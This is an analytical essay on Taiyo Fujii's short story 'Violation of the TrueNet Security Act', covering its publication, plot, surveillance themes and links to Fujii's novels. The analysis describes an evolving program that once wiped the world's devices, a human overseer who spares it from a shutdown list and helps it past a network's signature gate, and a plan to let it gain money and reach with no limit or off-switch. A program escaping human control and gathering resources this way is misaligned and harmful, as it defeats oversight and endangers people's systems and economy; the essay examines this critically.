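# Taiyo Fujii's "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act" in English Translation

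## The author, the story and its setting

*Violation of the TrueNet Security Act* is a short story by the Japanese science fiction writer Taiyo Fujii. It first appeared in Japanese in 2013, and Lightspeed, an online magazine of science fiction and fantasy, published Jim Hubbert's English translation in July 2015. The story is set in Tokyo in 2037. Twenty years earlier, search-engine software wiped every computer and phone it could reach and shut people out of the Internet. A guarded network, TrueNet, has since replaced the Internet. The narrator, Minami Takasawa, is an engineer past forty who spends his night shifts hunting for old Internet services that nobody switched off. One night he finds a service he wrote himself, which a program has been rewriting. The following evening he helps that program cross onto TrueNet, which is the crime in the English title.

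### Fujii and the Japanese original

Fujii was a software developer before he wrote fiction, and he made his name with a self-published novel, *Gene Mapper*, a thriller about genetically engineered crops. He told Gizmodo, in *Technology Will Save Our Future, According To Japanese SF Author Taiyo Fujii*, that the idea of writing a novel came to him after the earthquake and nuclear accident of 2011. He downloaded a dozen writing apps to his iPhone, wrote during his commute, and had a first draft after six months. He also built the e-book, using an early version of the EPUB 3.0 format. No reading software for that format had been released, so he built his own from a browser engine and a packaging system in Ruby.

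*Gene Mapper* went on sale in 2012 and became Amazon Japan's top Kindle bestseller of the year. The Japan Times (2015) reported that it sold more than 10,000 copies, which led Hayakawa, a leading Japanese publisher of science fiction, to approach Fujii. Hayakawa published a revised and expanded version in 2013. In Fujii's second novel, *Orbital Cloud* (2014), terrorists use a swarm of orbital drones. According to the *Orbital Cloud* page of Viz, its English publisher, the novel won both the Nihon SF Taisho and the Seiun Award, two of the main Japanese prizes for science fiction.

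The SF Encyclopedia entry *Fujii Taiyō* describes a recurring character type in Fujii's books, the technician or janitor who has to clear up what the computer age left behind, such as abandoned apps and hazardous old code. Minami is a janitor of this kind.

The story's Japanese title is "Collaboration" (コラボレーション, *Koraborēshon*). According to SF Encyclopedia, which doesn't give the issue, it appeared in *S-F Magazine* in 2013, the same year Hayakawa published *Gene Mapper*. Hayakawa reprinted it in August 2017 in *Kōsei-teki Sentō Kihan* ("A Fair War"), a paperback collection of five of Fujii's stories. Japan's National Diet Library catalogue lists "Collaboration" first in the book's contents (藤井 (2017), *公正的戦闘規範*).

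### The plot

Minami works in the Security department of a Tokyo company. Under the TrueNet Security Act, companies must search their firewall logs for "zombies", abandoned Internet services that still try to carry out their tasks, and a person has to sign off on each one. The company then sends the server's administrator a form letter asking for the zombie's removal. On a list of more than three hundred zombies, Minami spots SocialPay, a small payment service that he wrote as a graduation project and that once had a few hundred users. He takes it off the list. If anyone is going to shut it down, he wants to do it himself. He also thinks that if he could update the old code for TrueNet, his boss might promote him out of zombie duty. From home he reaches the server over Meshnet, a legal wireless network that the group Anonymous runs for access to the old Internet. The page still loads, but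 its colours are wrong, the layout is crumbling, and the code is full of passages he cannot read. At five in the morning he takes the problem to Chen, a brilliant younger colleague from China who started in Security and rose to Program Design.

Chen recognises the strange passages as quantum-computing code written in PHP, a web language that hardly anyone in 2037 remembers. Later that day he comes down to Minami's floor and opens a private conversation in augmented reality (AR), computer images and sound delivered through contact lenses and a chip near the eardrum. He won't say who changed the code, but he tells Minami to check the test log, fix the bugs, and connect that night from a net café called iFuze. There Minami meets his bodyguard, a talkative member of Anonymous who goes by Number Five. As Number Five watches, Minami finds that SocialPay has passed 3.8 billion revisions and is gaining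 about fifteen hundred every five seconds. The editor's logins all come from a network address that both men know from the day they lost the Internet. Minami concludes that the editor is the recovery program, the search-engine software that originally shut people out, and not a person. It keeps rewriting SocialPay to fix an error, but rewriting can't fix it because the server it is looking for is gone.

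So Minami gives it a new target, the payment services on TrueNet. Number Five protests that this would be illegal. Minami answers that servers that old cannot handle quantum encryption, and he assumes the attempt will fail, though he admits he may simply want SocialPay to win. It connects almost at once. No money moves because the account details are nonsense, but an Internet service is now running on the closed network. Chen sends his congratulations. Number Five had heard Chen talk of a coming "birth". He has now watched it without understanding it, and he resigns from Anonymous and walks out. Minami stays until dawn to watch the program work.

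In the morning Chen meets Minami outside a Starbucks near the office. Two officers approach the man at the next table, address him as Minami Takasawa and lead him away for violating the Act. The man is Number Five, whom Chen has arranged for the police to arrest in Minami's place. Chen expects them to discover the mistake soon. Minami can run after the officers and give himself up, or he can go underground with Anonymous. Chen wants him to lead the recovery program to more zombie services and help each of them onto TrueNet. The first step is to get SocialPay fully working, which would teach the program to move real money. When Minami brings up the danger of a second catastrophe, Chen asks why he is smiling, then vanishes, having been there only as an AR image. Minami wonders what will happen if the program enters the real economy, and whether it is his job to care. He decides to go on. He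 wants the joy of seeing a program achieve its purpose, and the company of "friends on the Internet. Not human, but friends no less."

The Japanese title comes from this last scene. Chen offers Minami a part in "humanity's collaboration with a new form of intelligence", and a few paragraphs later Minami longs to taste "that sweet collaboration" again. Readers of the original therefore start with the partnership in mind, rather than the offence named in the English title.

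### The Lockout and the Great Recovery

A server log fixes the date. When Minami lists who is logged in to SocialPay, the entries carry the time 19:12 on 23 December 2037. The story therefore opens on the night before and ends on the morning of Christmas Eve. The characters call the loss of the Internet the Lockout, and Minami puts it twenty years back. Two details bear him out. The copy of his old Mac that he starts up at home, which he had used to rescue emails and photographs after the Lockout, comes from a 2017 archive. And Number Five, trying to make sense of the revision count, works out that one revision a day since the Lockout would make seven thousand, or a little over nineteen years. These are round figures, but they agree on 2017 or soon after, only about four years ahead of the story's first readers. (Minami also remarks that TrueNet has been everywhere for twenty years. He must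 be rounding up, since he says elsewhere that it took a long time to build.)

The characters agree on what happened that day. Search engines took over the world's bandwidth, erased the data on every PC and mobile device they could reach, and forced a fresh installation of the operating system. Only a network address remained on the screen of Minami's MacBook.

Minami lists some of the theories about the cause: a government plot to push everyone onto a gated web, cyberterrorism, or a data recovery program that became self-aware and rebelled. Number Five starts with the theory that the recovery software had a bug and overwrote the operating systems by accident. Minami rejects this because the program was too thorough. Number Five comes to agree and adds that buggy software would not have got through the firewalls of all the data centres, and that reinstalling the system on so many kinds of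 device must have taken an enormous amount of trial and error. The phrase "trial and error" leads Minami to the view engineers have long favoured, that search companies used evolutionary algorithms, which make many variants of a program, test them and keep the best, and that these ran out of control. He believes the log is the proof.

He is partly right. The address links whatever is editing SocialPay to the Lockout, and the revisions come too fast for a person to have made them. This is good evidence for how the software broke into so many different machines, but much weaker evidence for why it did so, and Minami concedes that the forced reinstallations are still unexplained. The log would look the same if a government or a terrorist had released the software on purpose.

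Chen remembers the Lockout as a liberation. He tells Minami that he grew up in a Chinese village whose people were held prisoner as a tourist attraction, surrounded by irrigation moats and forbidden all but the simplest technology. When the Lockout shut down the surveillance cameras and searchlights, he escaped through the cold water. He wanted to know what had caused this, and later found traces of the recovery program on discarded servers in Shanghai. He then worked in city after city, looking for the right place for the program to develop. This account explains why he can contemplate a second Lockout so cheerfully, but only his word supports it, and he gives it while recruiting Minami, who is just realising that the young face he knows may have been an avatar all along.

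The rebuilding that followed is known as the Great Recovery. Engineers slowly won back the stolen bandwidth and replaced the Internet with TrueNet, which admits only services that can prove their identity with a quantum digital signature. The web built on TrueNet depended on quantum algorithms, which Minami never got around to studying. He would have been in his early twenties or a little older at the time. Two decades later, that kind of programming is beyond him, and his employer gives him no credit for knowing the old kind. His bitterness about this, and about Chen's rise, drives the first half of the story. He goes back to SocialPay, the one place he has found where his obsolete skill still works.

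The Great Recovery also left much of the old Internet in place, especially in Japan. Minami says the country never quite decided what to do with its stranded servers. Chen, who searched in Ho Chi Minh City, Chennai, Hong Kong and Dublin before coming to Tokyo, says more bluntly that the Japanese wait for somebody else to make decisions, so tens of thousands of servers stayed on and the recovery program thrived in them.

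### The link with *Gene Mapper*

Fujii's Japanese readers already knew of TrueNet. He told Lupo in *Author Spotlight*, an interview for the same magazine, that the story shares its background with *Gene Mapper*, so he "only set up the drama" here. This is why the story covers its history so briskly, with Minami recounting the Lockout and the Great Recovery in a few paragraphs on his walk to the station, as if they were common knowledge. Gizmodo recommended the story to readers of the novel as a tie-in.

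The novel *Gene Mapper* follows Hayashida, a freelance designer of crop genes, who learns that a project he worked on is collapsing, suspects sabotage and travels to Vietnam to find out. SF Encyclopedia describes its TrueNet as "heavily policed", the successor to the free-for-all of the Internet. Future SF's author profile, *Taiyo Fujii*, lists AR communication, engineered plants and terrorism against infrastructure as the novel's subjects. *Gene Mapper* mostly broadens the story's setting, showing a biotechnology business that runs on the same network Minami knows from a desk in Security. Some of that biotechnology also appears in the background of the story. Tokyo's roads are paved with a living asphalt that is secreted by engineered coral and soaks up pollution, and Minami runs across it because of an urban legend that it eats dead animals. Readers can follow the story's plot without knowing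 any of this.

### Where the story came from

Fujii told Lupo that the story began when he found that his fingers remembered the old password of his web server, and he started to imagine an ordinary engineer running his own program again after decades. The scene where Minami first logs in closely follows this incident. Minami cannot think what to type at the command line, so he fetches his dead MacBook from the closet, lays a virtual keyboard over the real keys and rests his fingers on them. He then types the command at once.

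Fujii also said in the interview that he built the story in layers, with TrueNet, the old Internet and the physical city on top of one another, because people already live in a layered world and some of its layers have sunk. He had an account on a Japanese social network that lost out to Twitter, and when it closed, he said, "my old persona was gone at that moment."

Minami's login name in the Internet days was Tigerseye, and he cringes when it comes up on the screen. For twenty years he has thought of his younger self as lost. Yet in the server log at iFuze, every session the recovery program has open is running under the name Tigerseye, and something has been using the account to work on his old code.

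Fujii said that he had given the story a gritty flavour but that "at the same time I was Minami", cheering for the coming world to be exciting. SF Encyclopedia describes his use of cyberpunk themes as cynical. Chen's treatment of Number Five fits that description well enough, but Minami's happiness in the final lines does not, and Fujii seems to have intended it sincerely.

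## How TrueNet controls and watches people, and the comparison with "Hello World"

Two barriers separate the old Internet from TrueNet. The firewall blocks any service without a quantum digital signature, and under the TrueNet Security Act, people then work on the services it has blocked. Minami does this work at night for the overtime, but he can't see the point of it, since a zombie on a server with twenty-year-old settings has no chance of passing the signature check.

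### Signatures, logs and form letters

Zombies leave many traces in a company's firewall log as they keep sending mail to addresses that no longer exist, pushing advertisements that reach no one, and paying money into dead accounts. Most companies give their trackers, the staff who approve each address, a printed list to tick. Minami's employer has automated the ticking, so he only has to look at each line.

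Fujii never explains why a human must sign off. Presumably the lawmakers wanted somebody to take responsibility before a company asked a stranger to destroy a running service. If so, the automated version defeats the purpose, because it can confirm that Minami's eyes rested on an address but not that he thought about it. The scene in Lightspeed shows this. Minami finishes the whole list and hears that the letter is ready to send. He notices SocialPay only afterwards, while idly scrolling back through more than three hundred entries. He had already approved his own program for termination without recognising it. He deletes the entry and sends the letter, and nobody asks him why he made the change.

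The form letter is also a weak tool. After twenty years, some of the administrators it is meant for must have moved on or died, and in the story no inspector follows it up and no owner pays a fine for ignoring it. The log records only services that have tried to contact that particular company, so it misses any server that never does. It isn't surprising, then, that so many of Japan's stranded machines are still running. Chen tells Minami that the recovery program has this freedom only in Japan, which would mean that other countries cleaned up more thoroughly. But he says this while trying to recruit Minami, and no other character confirms it.

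Minami's case for leaving zombies alone depends on the signature check being unbeatable, but by the following evening he has helped to beat it. Whoever wrote the Act was therefore right to worry about old services, which Minami had thought harmless. But the procedure the Act prescribes is a poor defence, because it leaves SocialPay's fate to Minami, who is tired and sentimentally attached to it.

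### What the Act forbids

Fujii never quotes the Act, so readers must infer its terms from the characters' conversations and one on-screen notice. Minami sees the notice on the welcome screen when he connects from home through Meshnet, whose portable, unsecured gateways each reach only a few hundred yards but can be found almost anywhere in Tokyo. According to the notice, "connecting to the Internet is legal", violating the TrueNet Security Act is not, and he should play nice.

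Looking at the old Internet is therefore lawful, and Minami assumes that he may also copy his code from it. He understands the offence as getting an old service past TrueNet's gate by giving it a quantum access code. He lacks the skill to do this, so he isn't worried. Number Five describes the offence the same way when he sees what Minami is about to do at the net café.

At the café, Minami tells himself that he has broken no law so far, although he has already kept SocialPay off a list that the Act obliges his company to compile. Fujii leaves open whether that omission is a crime, and Minami never considers the question. He then knowingly sets the recovery program to decrypt an access code and connect. He believes the old server can't handle quantum encryption, but expecting the attempt to fail is a weak defence for making it. Even after the connection succeeds, Minami doesn't think he has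 done anything wrong.

The only indication of punishment is Chen's remark that Number Five will be "a member of society again in a few months". Number Five is the wrong man, so this is a poor guide to what Minami would face. Chen calls the offence a violation of state security, which sounds like it would carry a heavier punishment.

Meshnet is legal, but its users don't feel safe. Number Five shows Minami a window to escape through and mentions that Chen left by it that morning. Minami wonders why anyone would need an escape route from a legal network. He gets no answer, but Chen's interest in putting old services onto TrueNet would be reason enough to need one.

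### Surveillance at work

An employer does the closest watching in the story, using equipment that Chen set up two years earlier when he was still a worker in Security. His system detects where a tracker is looking by combining readings from the tracker's contact lenses, the office cameras and motion detectors, pressure sensors in the furniture and infrared heat sensors. The list of addresses scrolls only while Minami reads it in order, and it stops and jitters when his attention wanders. Chen advises concentrating and getting it over with quickly. The system gives its instructions in a synthetic copy of Chen's voice, through the chip beside Minami's eardrum.

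Younger trackers began to complain within a few months. Minami has never heard the older ones complain, and he thinks this is because they enjoy spotting services they remember from the Internet. Their lack of options may matter as much as their nostalgia, since an engineer of Minami's age with no quantum training has few other jobs to go to.

Chen built the system to speed up a legal chore, but it has since taken on other functions. On the night the story opens, the voice tells Minami that he has ten minutes to leave the building and must complete a security check first, and he realises that the system now monitors entry and exit too. During the day, staff must also follow smaller rules, such as keeping their virtual workspaces to the size of a standard monitor, even though the advantage of AR is the room it gives. When Minami's display spreads too far, his supervisor, a woman about Chen's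 age, comments on it and covers half of it up.

Private Mode would give him some relief, but the company forbids it to workers in Security. It muffles the user's conversation, suppresses surrounding noise through the ear chip, and uses feedback chips to numb the face and throat so that others can't read the user's expressions or lips. Colleagues see an avatar of the user busy at his desk. Chen invites Minami into Private Mode in the middle of the Security floor, apologises when Minami reminds him of the ban, and then opens it anyway. "Don't forget, I'm sysadmin too," he explains. "I can break rules now and then."

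Chen holds the same kind of power in Anonymous, where he is Number One. He names the Meshnet node nearest to Minami's home and announces that he will shut it down, which forces Minami to connect from the café. There Minami discovers that Chen has made him Number Two without asking, and that two node administrators who meet are automatically in Private Mode. Chen arranges both of the private conversations Minami has that day. In both the company and the underground, privacy comes with administrator's rights, which Chen hands out.

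### Surveillance in the street

Outside the office, Minami relies on the free Anonymous Cape, which makes him appear as a faceless grey figure to anyone using AR. The software also changes what he sees and hears. Other people turn grey, cars lose their make and model, signs go black except for the minimum he needs to find his way, and strangers' conversations become babble. He considers this a fair trade, because others can't see him and he doesn't have to see their "pathetic attempts to look special" or advertisements for things he doesn't want. But the cape also makes him lonely, and after a night of hunting zombies, seeing his own full-colour body among the grey ones makes him feel like a loser.

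The protection has two limits. A grain of sand in the eye is enough to disturb the contact lenses, and colour and faces then leak back into the crowd. A corneal implant would prevent this, but it is expensive, and Minami doubts that it is worth buying when "any cop with a warrant" can defeat the Cape. (Chen later offers him a better version that he says the security services can't crack.)

Private Mode has a similar weakness. The police hold one of its quantum keys, and Number Five asks Minami not to use names even inside it, since nobody can be sure who is listening. Number Five worries about what the police are technically able to do, but Minami is calmer because he knows they need a warrant. Nobody in the story catches the police listening without permission or shows how a court would find out if they did. Fujii returned to police surveillance in the novel *Big Data Connect* (2015), where,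 according to SF Encyclopedia, criminals use people's online metadata to stalk and attack them, and the police can respond with much the same methods.

### The arrest of Number Five

In the story's one police operation, the police follow the warrant rule but still take away the wrong man. On the morning after SocialPay's connection, Chen stops Minami in the street and offers him a coffee, and Minami sits down on a Starbucks terrace. Two people in the grey of the Cape come up to the next table. One sits down and the other goes inside. Then two men with visible faces and cropped hair walk over, and one of them calls Minami's name. Minami is so startled that his knees hit the table.

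The officers have come for the grey man at the next table. One drops a sheaf of papers in front of him, addresses him as Takasawa and asks him to disable his Cape and join the police in a private channel. The officer adds that the man had better agree, because they have a warrant to remove his Cape on the spot. The man stands up. Their words turn to babble, all three figures go grey, and they leave together.

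Chen tells Minami, "I had him arrested in your place," and identifies the man as Number Five. Fujii doesn't explain how Chen arranged the arrest, but he hints that Chen had help. The person who arrived with Number Five comes out of the shop and silently sets a latte in front of Minami. Chen is present only as an AR image, so he couldn't have carried it himself. The companion evidently works for Chen and may well have led Number Five to the table.

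It is harder to tell whether Number Five agreed to this. Chen says that he had wanted to leave Anonymous for some time and that the timing was perfect, but that doesn't show he consented. Number Five speaks when the papers land in front of him. Minami badly needs to hear what he says, but can't make out the words because his own Cape, the software that blocks out other people's chatter, is scrambling them.

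TrueNet's verification could not have stopped the police from accepting a suspect under another man's name, because quantum signatures identify only services. The officers call the man Takasawa while his face is still hidden. A warrant limits when they may remove a Cape, but it doesn't guarantee that the right person is underneath. The mistake and an unauthorized service's entry into TrueNet happen within less than a day.

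Chen loses nothing if the police discover the mistake. The charge under the Act now names Minami Takasawa, and once the officers learn whom they are holding, Minami's face "would be everywhere", so he can't simply go back to his desk. Minami is astonished that the police moved so fast, and Fujii doesn't explain how they got his name. They could have traced SocialPay to its creator. But Chen was able to choose whom they took, and he may have told them whom to look for.

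### Is TrueNet censored?

A few passages suggest that TrueNet is censored or state-controlled, but none of them is reliable evidence. The claim on Meshnet's welcome screen that the world needs the freedom of the Internet comes from a group with a cause. Chen, who speaks of state security, is hardly a neutral witness. Minami has heard that the Lockout itself was a government plot to force people onto a "gated web", but this is one of several rumours.

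The story shows no control of opinion. Nobody gets into trouble for something he wrote, no page disappears because of its contents, and no character mentions a forbidden subject. The gate checks only whether a service carries a valid signature, and the police come out because of a broken payment program that carries no message. The authorities also tolerate Meshnet, which would be an odd choice for a government that wanted to decide what its citizens read. They may tolerate it because it is harmless, since the old Internet holds mostly zombies and Chen himself calls Anonymous irrelevant, but that isn't evidence of censorship on TrueNet.

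"State-controlled" is harder to rule out. The police have a key to TrueNet and the law protects its gate, but Fujii never identifies who runs the network or issues its signatures. Whoever issues them could presumably refuse, and a service without a signature would disappear from the network just as a banned one would. The means of censorship may well exist, though no one in the story uses them. SF Encyclopedia calls the TrueNet of *Gene Mapper* "heavily policed", a weaker claim that fits better.

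Minami himself filters what he sees. According to SF Encyclopedia, Fujii's characters wear AR lenses to dull their perception of advertising and distraction rather than enhance their view, and Fujii took the idea "to a new level" in a later book.

### "Hello World"

Kōdansha published *Hello World* (ハロー・ワールド) in Tokyo in 2018. According to SF Encyclopedia, a group of hackers in the book develops an ad blocker that can also filter out government propaganda. In several foreign states it removes fake news, spam and subliminal advertising, with revolutionary consequences, because people understand their situation differently once these are gone. The entry connects the book to the TrueNet story through the theme of filtering and doesn't call it a sequel.

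Only a small part of Fujii's *Hello, World!* is available in English. In 2020 the Kobe publisher Maplopo issued a translation by Reiko Seri and Doc Kane of a passage from near the start, pages 8 to 10 of the Japanese edition. The passage ends well before any ad blocker appears, but it introduces the narrator, Yasuhiro Fuzui, and the two friends he is eating with: Atsushi Kuruwaze, a gifted engineer at Google, and Jin Yin Wang, a Chinese-speaking colleague from Yasuhiro's office. They are discussing Yasuhiro's T-shirt, which has "Keeper of the Code" across the chest and "Hello, world!" on the sleeve. When Wang asks what the sleeve means, Yasuhiro calls it a good-luck charm. Kuruwaze corrects him, explaining that it is the text beginners traditionally make their first program display, after an example in the first textbook on the C language.

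Kuruwaze got his shirt at Apple's annual developer conference, on a trip his employer paid for. Admission costs $1,599, and the whole trip from Japan comes to more than 500,000 yen. Yasuhiro's shirt was a souvenir from somebody else.

Yasuhiro seems to be another "ordinary computer engineer", as Fujii described Minami to Lupo, and both men envy a more successful engineer. Minami envies Chen bitterly, but Yasuhiro's envy of Kuruwaze is mild enough that he cuts short his friend's lecture on programming languages. Both characters are also close to Fujii himself, who spells Yasuhiro's given name 泰洋, one character away from his own, 太洋.

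In both plots, too, a program built for a modest purpose turns out to matter far beyond it. SocialPay was a student's tool for small payments with discount coupons, and it becomes the recovery program's way onto TrueNet. The ad blocker was made to remove a nuisance and ends up unsettling governments. The similarity is limited, though, because the programs become important in different ways. The ad blocker is still doing its own job when it catches propaganda, presumably because propaganda reaches people in the same way as advertising. SocialPay becomes important because a different program has rewritten it billions of times.

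*Hello World* opens in a setting very much like the present, with Google and Apple as places where people work or hope to be invited. "Violation" is set in the Tokyo of 2037, where real companies other than Starbucks appear mostly through relics, such as Minami's dead MacBook and the defunct payment service that SocialPay keeps trying to connect to. Fujii gives the network address of the search company behind the Lockout but never its name.

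The politics differ even more. In *Hello World* governments show their citizens false or manipulative material, and people who install an ad blocker discover this when the material disappears. Minami's government hardly appears, apart from a law about old servers and two polite men with a warrant. His own filter, the Cape, has no public effect. He puts it on so that he can walk to the station without looking at anyone.

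## How the recovery program gets onto TrueNet

The recovery program uses an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that borrows from natural selection. Suppose a courier firm wants a short route through fifty addresses. A programmer could have a computer generate a hundred random routes, measure them, discard the longest and copy the shortest with small changes, such as swapping two stops. The computer then repeats the process with the new batch. After many rounds the surviving routes are usually short, although the programmer supplied only the starting material, the ways of varying it and the test, not a method for planning routes.

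The test has to reward partial success, with a slightly shorter route scoring slightly better, so that the computer can select it. If every candidate fails in the same way, the search is no better than guessing.

### A test that no version can pass

In the story, the candidates are versions of SocialPay. The recovery program changes the code, tests it and changes it again. The page still loads after billions of revisions, and Minami infers that they can't be random, because random changes would have broken it. Even the passages that look like garbage cause no browser errors. He finds ordinary PHP that the program has expertly tidied, with new variable names and fewer redundancies, next to bloated, wandering stretches. Selection could well produce this mixture, because a change that breaks the page fails the test, while useless but harmless code can stay.

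SocialPay tries to reach a payment company's server at an address that no longer responds, so the test log keeps showing the same error, "server not found". No change to SocialPay's code can bring that server back. Every version gets the same result, however good it is, so the recovery program has no basis for choosing one over another and keeps running.

Minami sees the trouble as soon as he opens the log, because he can look for a cause outside the code. He has already felt sorry for whoever is editing it. The edits remind him of his own work in the Internet days, when he would rewrite a broken program hoping that cleaning it up would fix a bug he hadn't found.

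### The version count

Minami lists the versions with Git, a tool for recording changes to code. The newest label in the Lightspeed text is 3.805524525e+9, or 3,805,524,525. Number Five says that one version a second since the Lockout would have produced only six hundred million. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so the average is about six versions a second.

When Minami repeats the command, the count has risen by 1,506 in five seconds, or about 300 a second, fifty times the average. At that rate, the program would have reached its total in about 146 days, starting from zero at the end of July 2037.

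The program therefore can't have kept up this pace for twenty years. It may have sped up, worked on SocialPay only now and then, or reached SocialPay late. Fujii doesn't say which. Speeding up would fit Chen's account that the program has been evolving and spreading across Japan's old servers. Working on SocialPay now and then is also plausible, since Minami says the program has made almost four billion versions "on SocialPay alone", which implies that it edits other services too.

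The user log lists sessions numbered 1245, 1246 and 1247, which may explain how the program manages 300 versions a second. If more than 1,200 sessions are open at once, each has to finish a version only about every four seconds.

### From the shutdown list to a live connection

SocialPay should have been stopped at the shutdown list, and a fully automatic process would have sent the letter with SocialPay still in it. The Act requires a human to sign off as a safety check, but this only helps if that person has no stake in the answer. Minami is too attached to his own work to leave it on the list, so the check ends up sparing the zombie.

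Minami gets into the server easily, with the only password he has ever used. A warning appears when he connects, and he ignores it and presses Return. Fujii doesn't give its wording, but SSH, the program Minami is using, typically warns users when it can't confirm a server's identity. If this was the usual warning, it was an early hint of what Minami concludes by the following evening, that the server can't be the same as it was twenty years ago.

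Chen is the next person who could have stopped the program. When Minami shares the strange file with him, he runs a security scan, which marks it safe. The quantum code in the file appears to be inert, so there may have been nothing to find. Chen knows much more about the code than a scan could show, but he wants the program on TrueNet, so he tells Minami to read the test log and fix the bugs.

At the net café, Minami works out that the editor is the software behind the Lockout. After some hesitation, he opens the test log and sees the error. He then brings up a list of payment services active on TrueNet, enters their details into SocialPay and writes a simple script that redirects the old address to the new network. The programming is modest for what Rothman (2015), in *Lightspeed #62, July 2015*, calls "a Super Hacker story", but it gives the recovery program a test that some version can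 pass, which the program couldn't have produced by rewriting code. To pass, it has to decrypt a quantum access code and connect.

Number Five objects as soon as the list appears, and Minami replies that servers of this age can't do quantum encryption. Number Five then asks what will happen if this server can use TrueNet. It is the right question, but he can't easily press it, because Chen sent him to watch for the police and he has already admitted that he doesn't understand Chen's work. Minami ignores him, despite having good reason to doubt his own claim. The night before, he found quantum code in SocialPay, which Chen identified as Q, a language for modelling quantum calculations. Minutes before Number Five's question, he noticed more of it among the revisions. Instead of weighing this evidence, he tells himself that he has done enough work, or that maybe he just wants SocialPay to win.

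When Minami commits the new file, the test runs and the service goes live without anybody's approval. By the time Number Five grabs him by the shoulder, SocialPay is already reading its queue of payments. A message then appears confirming that it has connected to PayPal at an address beginning with "httpq", apparently TrueNet's version of "http". Minami had called PayPal defunct, but it or a successor must have been running on TrueNet, where SocialPay couldn't reach it.

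The program gets past the signature check, the barrier Minami trusted most, within moments. At 300 versions a second, it could have tried only a few thousand variants while Number Five was arguing. Trial and error wouldn't find a digital key that fast, especially since a nearly correct key is normally as useless as a completely wrong one. A way through must already have been in place. Minami concludes much the same, reasoning that neither the code nor the server could be what it was twenty years ago, because the recovery program had tested code that included the quantum modeller.

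Minami doesn't ask who changed the server. Chen had told him that Q code depends on the chip that runs it, and software can't install a chip. Chen may have helped the program get through. At five that morning he offered to turn the quantum code into something functional, and in the afternoon he said he had finished, but he never shows Minami the result. Number Five mentions that Chen was at the café that same morning. The next day Chen tells Minami, "We fixed SocialPay, you and me." He may only mean that he gave the instructions and Minami followed them. But if Chen had put working quantum code on the server, that would explain how a program that had been stuck for so long got through in seconds.

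No one in the story disconnects SocialPay afterwards, either. It keeps sending invalid payment requests until dawn while Minami watches. The police come for a person in the morning, and neither they nor Chen mentions any attempt to shut the service down.

### Is the program intelligent?

Minami and Chen argue about this on the café terrace just after the arrest. Minami says it is a program that uses evolutionary algorithms to endlessly generate random, viable revisions. "They're not an AI," he adds, and is startled that he said "they". At the net café, he had taken the editor for a man and then called the program "it". From here on, he thinks of the program as "they" and finally as friends.

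Chen doesn't answer the point about the algorithm and asks why Minami helped. Minami objects, correctly, that they were talking about the program, not about him. Chen still asks whether the connection felt like seeing a friend hit a home run, or watching Sisyphus get his boulder to the top of the hill. Minami feels cornered, because he had almost shouted with joy. But his joy is evidence of how he feels about software, and he might have felt the same about any program of his that ran again after twenty years.

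Chen makes a better argument only when he describes his plan. Given a goal, the program can produce hundreds of millions of working pieces of code and set them against one another. With TrueNet's computing power, he says, it will "develop astonishing intelligence". Minami could accept this forecast without taking back anything he said about how the program works now. They disagree over whether a blind search deserves to be called intelligent once its results are good enough.

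The program's record supports both of them. During the Lockout it got through the firewalls of the world's data centres and reinstalled the operating systems of many kinds of device. It has since built quantum code into PHP, which surprises even Chen. But it spent what may have been years rewriting SocialPay to fix a fault that Minami found by reading a log. After the connection it makes the same kind of mistake, altering account codes at random to pay accounts that don't exist. It is very good at meeting a goal but shows no sign of checking whether the goal can be met. Minami takes this persistence for a virtue and calls the program "the ideal software engineer".

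No character knows whether the program can choose its own goal. In the main action, Minami chooses one for it. Knowing why the Lockout happened might settle the question, but no one does. Tilton (2015), in *Lois Tilton reviews Short Fiction, early July 2015*, says the program malfunctioned, but Minami rejects that theory, and the program's self-awareness is only a rumour.

### What Chen wants

After escaping from the village, Chen was living in Shanghai under a stolen Anonymous account when he found traces of the program. He recognised that only evolutionary algorithms could have refined its code, and he admired its simplicity and elegance. He saw that "anything would be possible" if somebody combined the program with TrueNet's resources.

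The zombies that Minami is to help across are the program's wings, Chen says, because they have "a window into the real world". An abandoned mail service can still send messages, and a payment service can move money if it has valid accounts. He says the program can do the rest of the work itself but needs a person to get it over the last barrier. In SocialPay's case, the program could rewrite the code indefinitely, but somebody had to tell it where the payment services had gone.

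SocialPay comes first, and Chen proposes to pay Minami's expenses through it. Minami sees at once that he will have to set up an anonymous account and link it to another one that he can use safely, and that the program will learn by watching him. It would then be able "to buy anything".

Chen never says what goal he would set for the program once it had money and computing power, and he mentions no limit on what it could do and no way to stop it. Minami thinks Chen is obsessed with power, and Chen's treatment of other people supports this. He grew up among people whose captors decided how they lived, yet he gives Minami a rank in Anonymous without asking and makes him a wanted man.

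Chen may have been preparing for this for some time. When Minami contacts him at five in the morning, Chen answers instantly, and his AR meeting space is already set to allow file sharing, which strikes Minami as "prescient". Chen later says that "we've been waiting for a breakthrough like SocialPay for a long time." He also built the system that put SocialPay in front of Minami, but Minami noticed the entry by luck, while scrolling idly through a list he had already finished. Chen seems more likely to have been ready for an opportunity than to have planned this one.

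### Minami's choice

When Minami raises his fear of another Lockout, Chen asks him why he is smiling, and he has no reply. The question is a clever way to end the conversation, but Minami could be smiling at an idea that is still dangerous, and Chen has offered no reason to think a second Lockout unlikely. It could also be worse than the first, because the program attacked computers and phones then, and by 2037 people wear networked devices in their eyes and ears.

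Minami isn't entirely free to refuse, since the police will soon discover their mistake. But he doesn't mention them when he explains his decision. He wants to work with the program again and see it reach heights he can't imagine. He asks himself, "Was it my job to care?" when he considers what might follow if it got into the real economy.

Minami had also tried to tell Chen, falsely, that he didn't know he was opening a gateway. Number Five had warned him, and Minami had set the program the task of connecting to TrueNet. When Chen asks whether he would have acted differently had he known, Minami admits to himself that of course he would still have done it.

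### Does the ending endorse him?

Fujii's own comments suggest that the answer is yes. Lupo described the ending to him as "a brilliant renewal" for Minami and his society, and asked whether he had been tempted to write something grittier. Fujii didn't dispute the description. He answered that he "was Minami" and cheered for the coming world, which shows sympathy with Minami's excitement. But he didn't say that Minami was right to help Chen, and the coming world could be exciting without being safe.

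Fujii's general view of technology is more clearly hopeful. When Gizmodo asked whether technology could deliver a better future, he said "Yes!" and gave his family as an example. He and his wife had a son through in vitro fertilisation. A sonogram showed that the baby was breech, so they chose a Caesarean, and a surgeon then stopped his wife's bleeding with a stent. Fujii granted that technology can kill people and eliminate jobs, but he expected it to make tomorrow better than today on the whole. The example does little to support Minami's case, though, because trained people controlled the technology at each stage and were trying to protect a patient.

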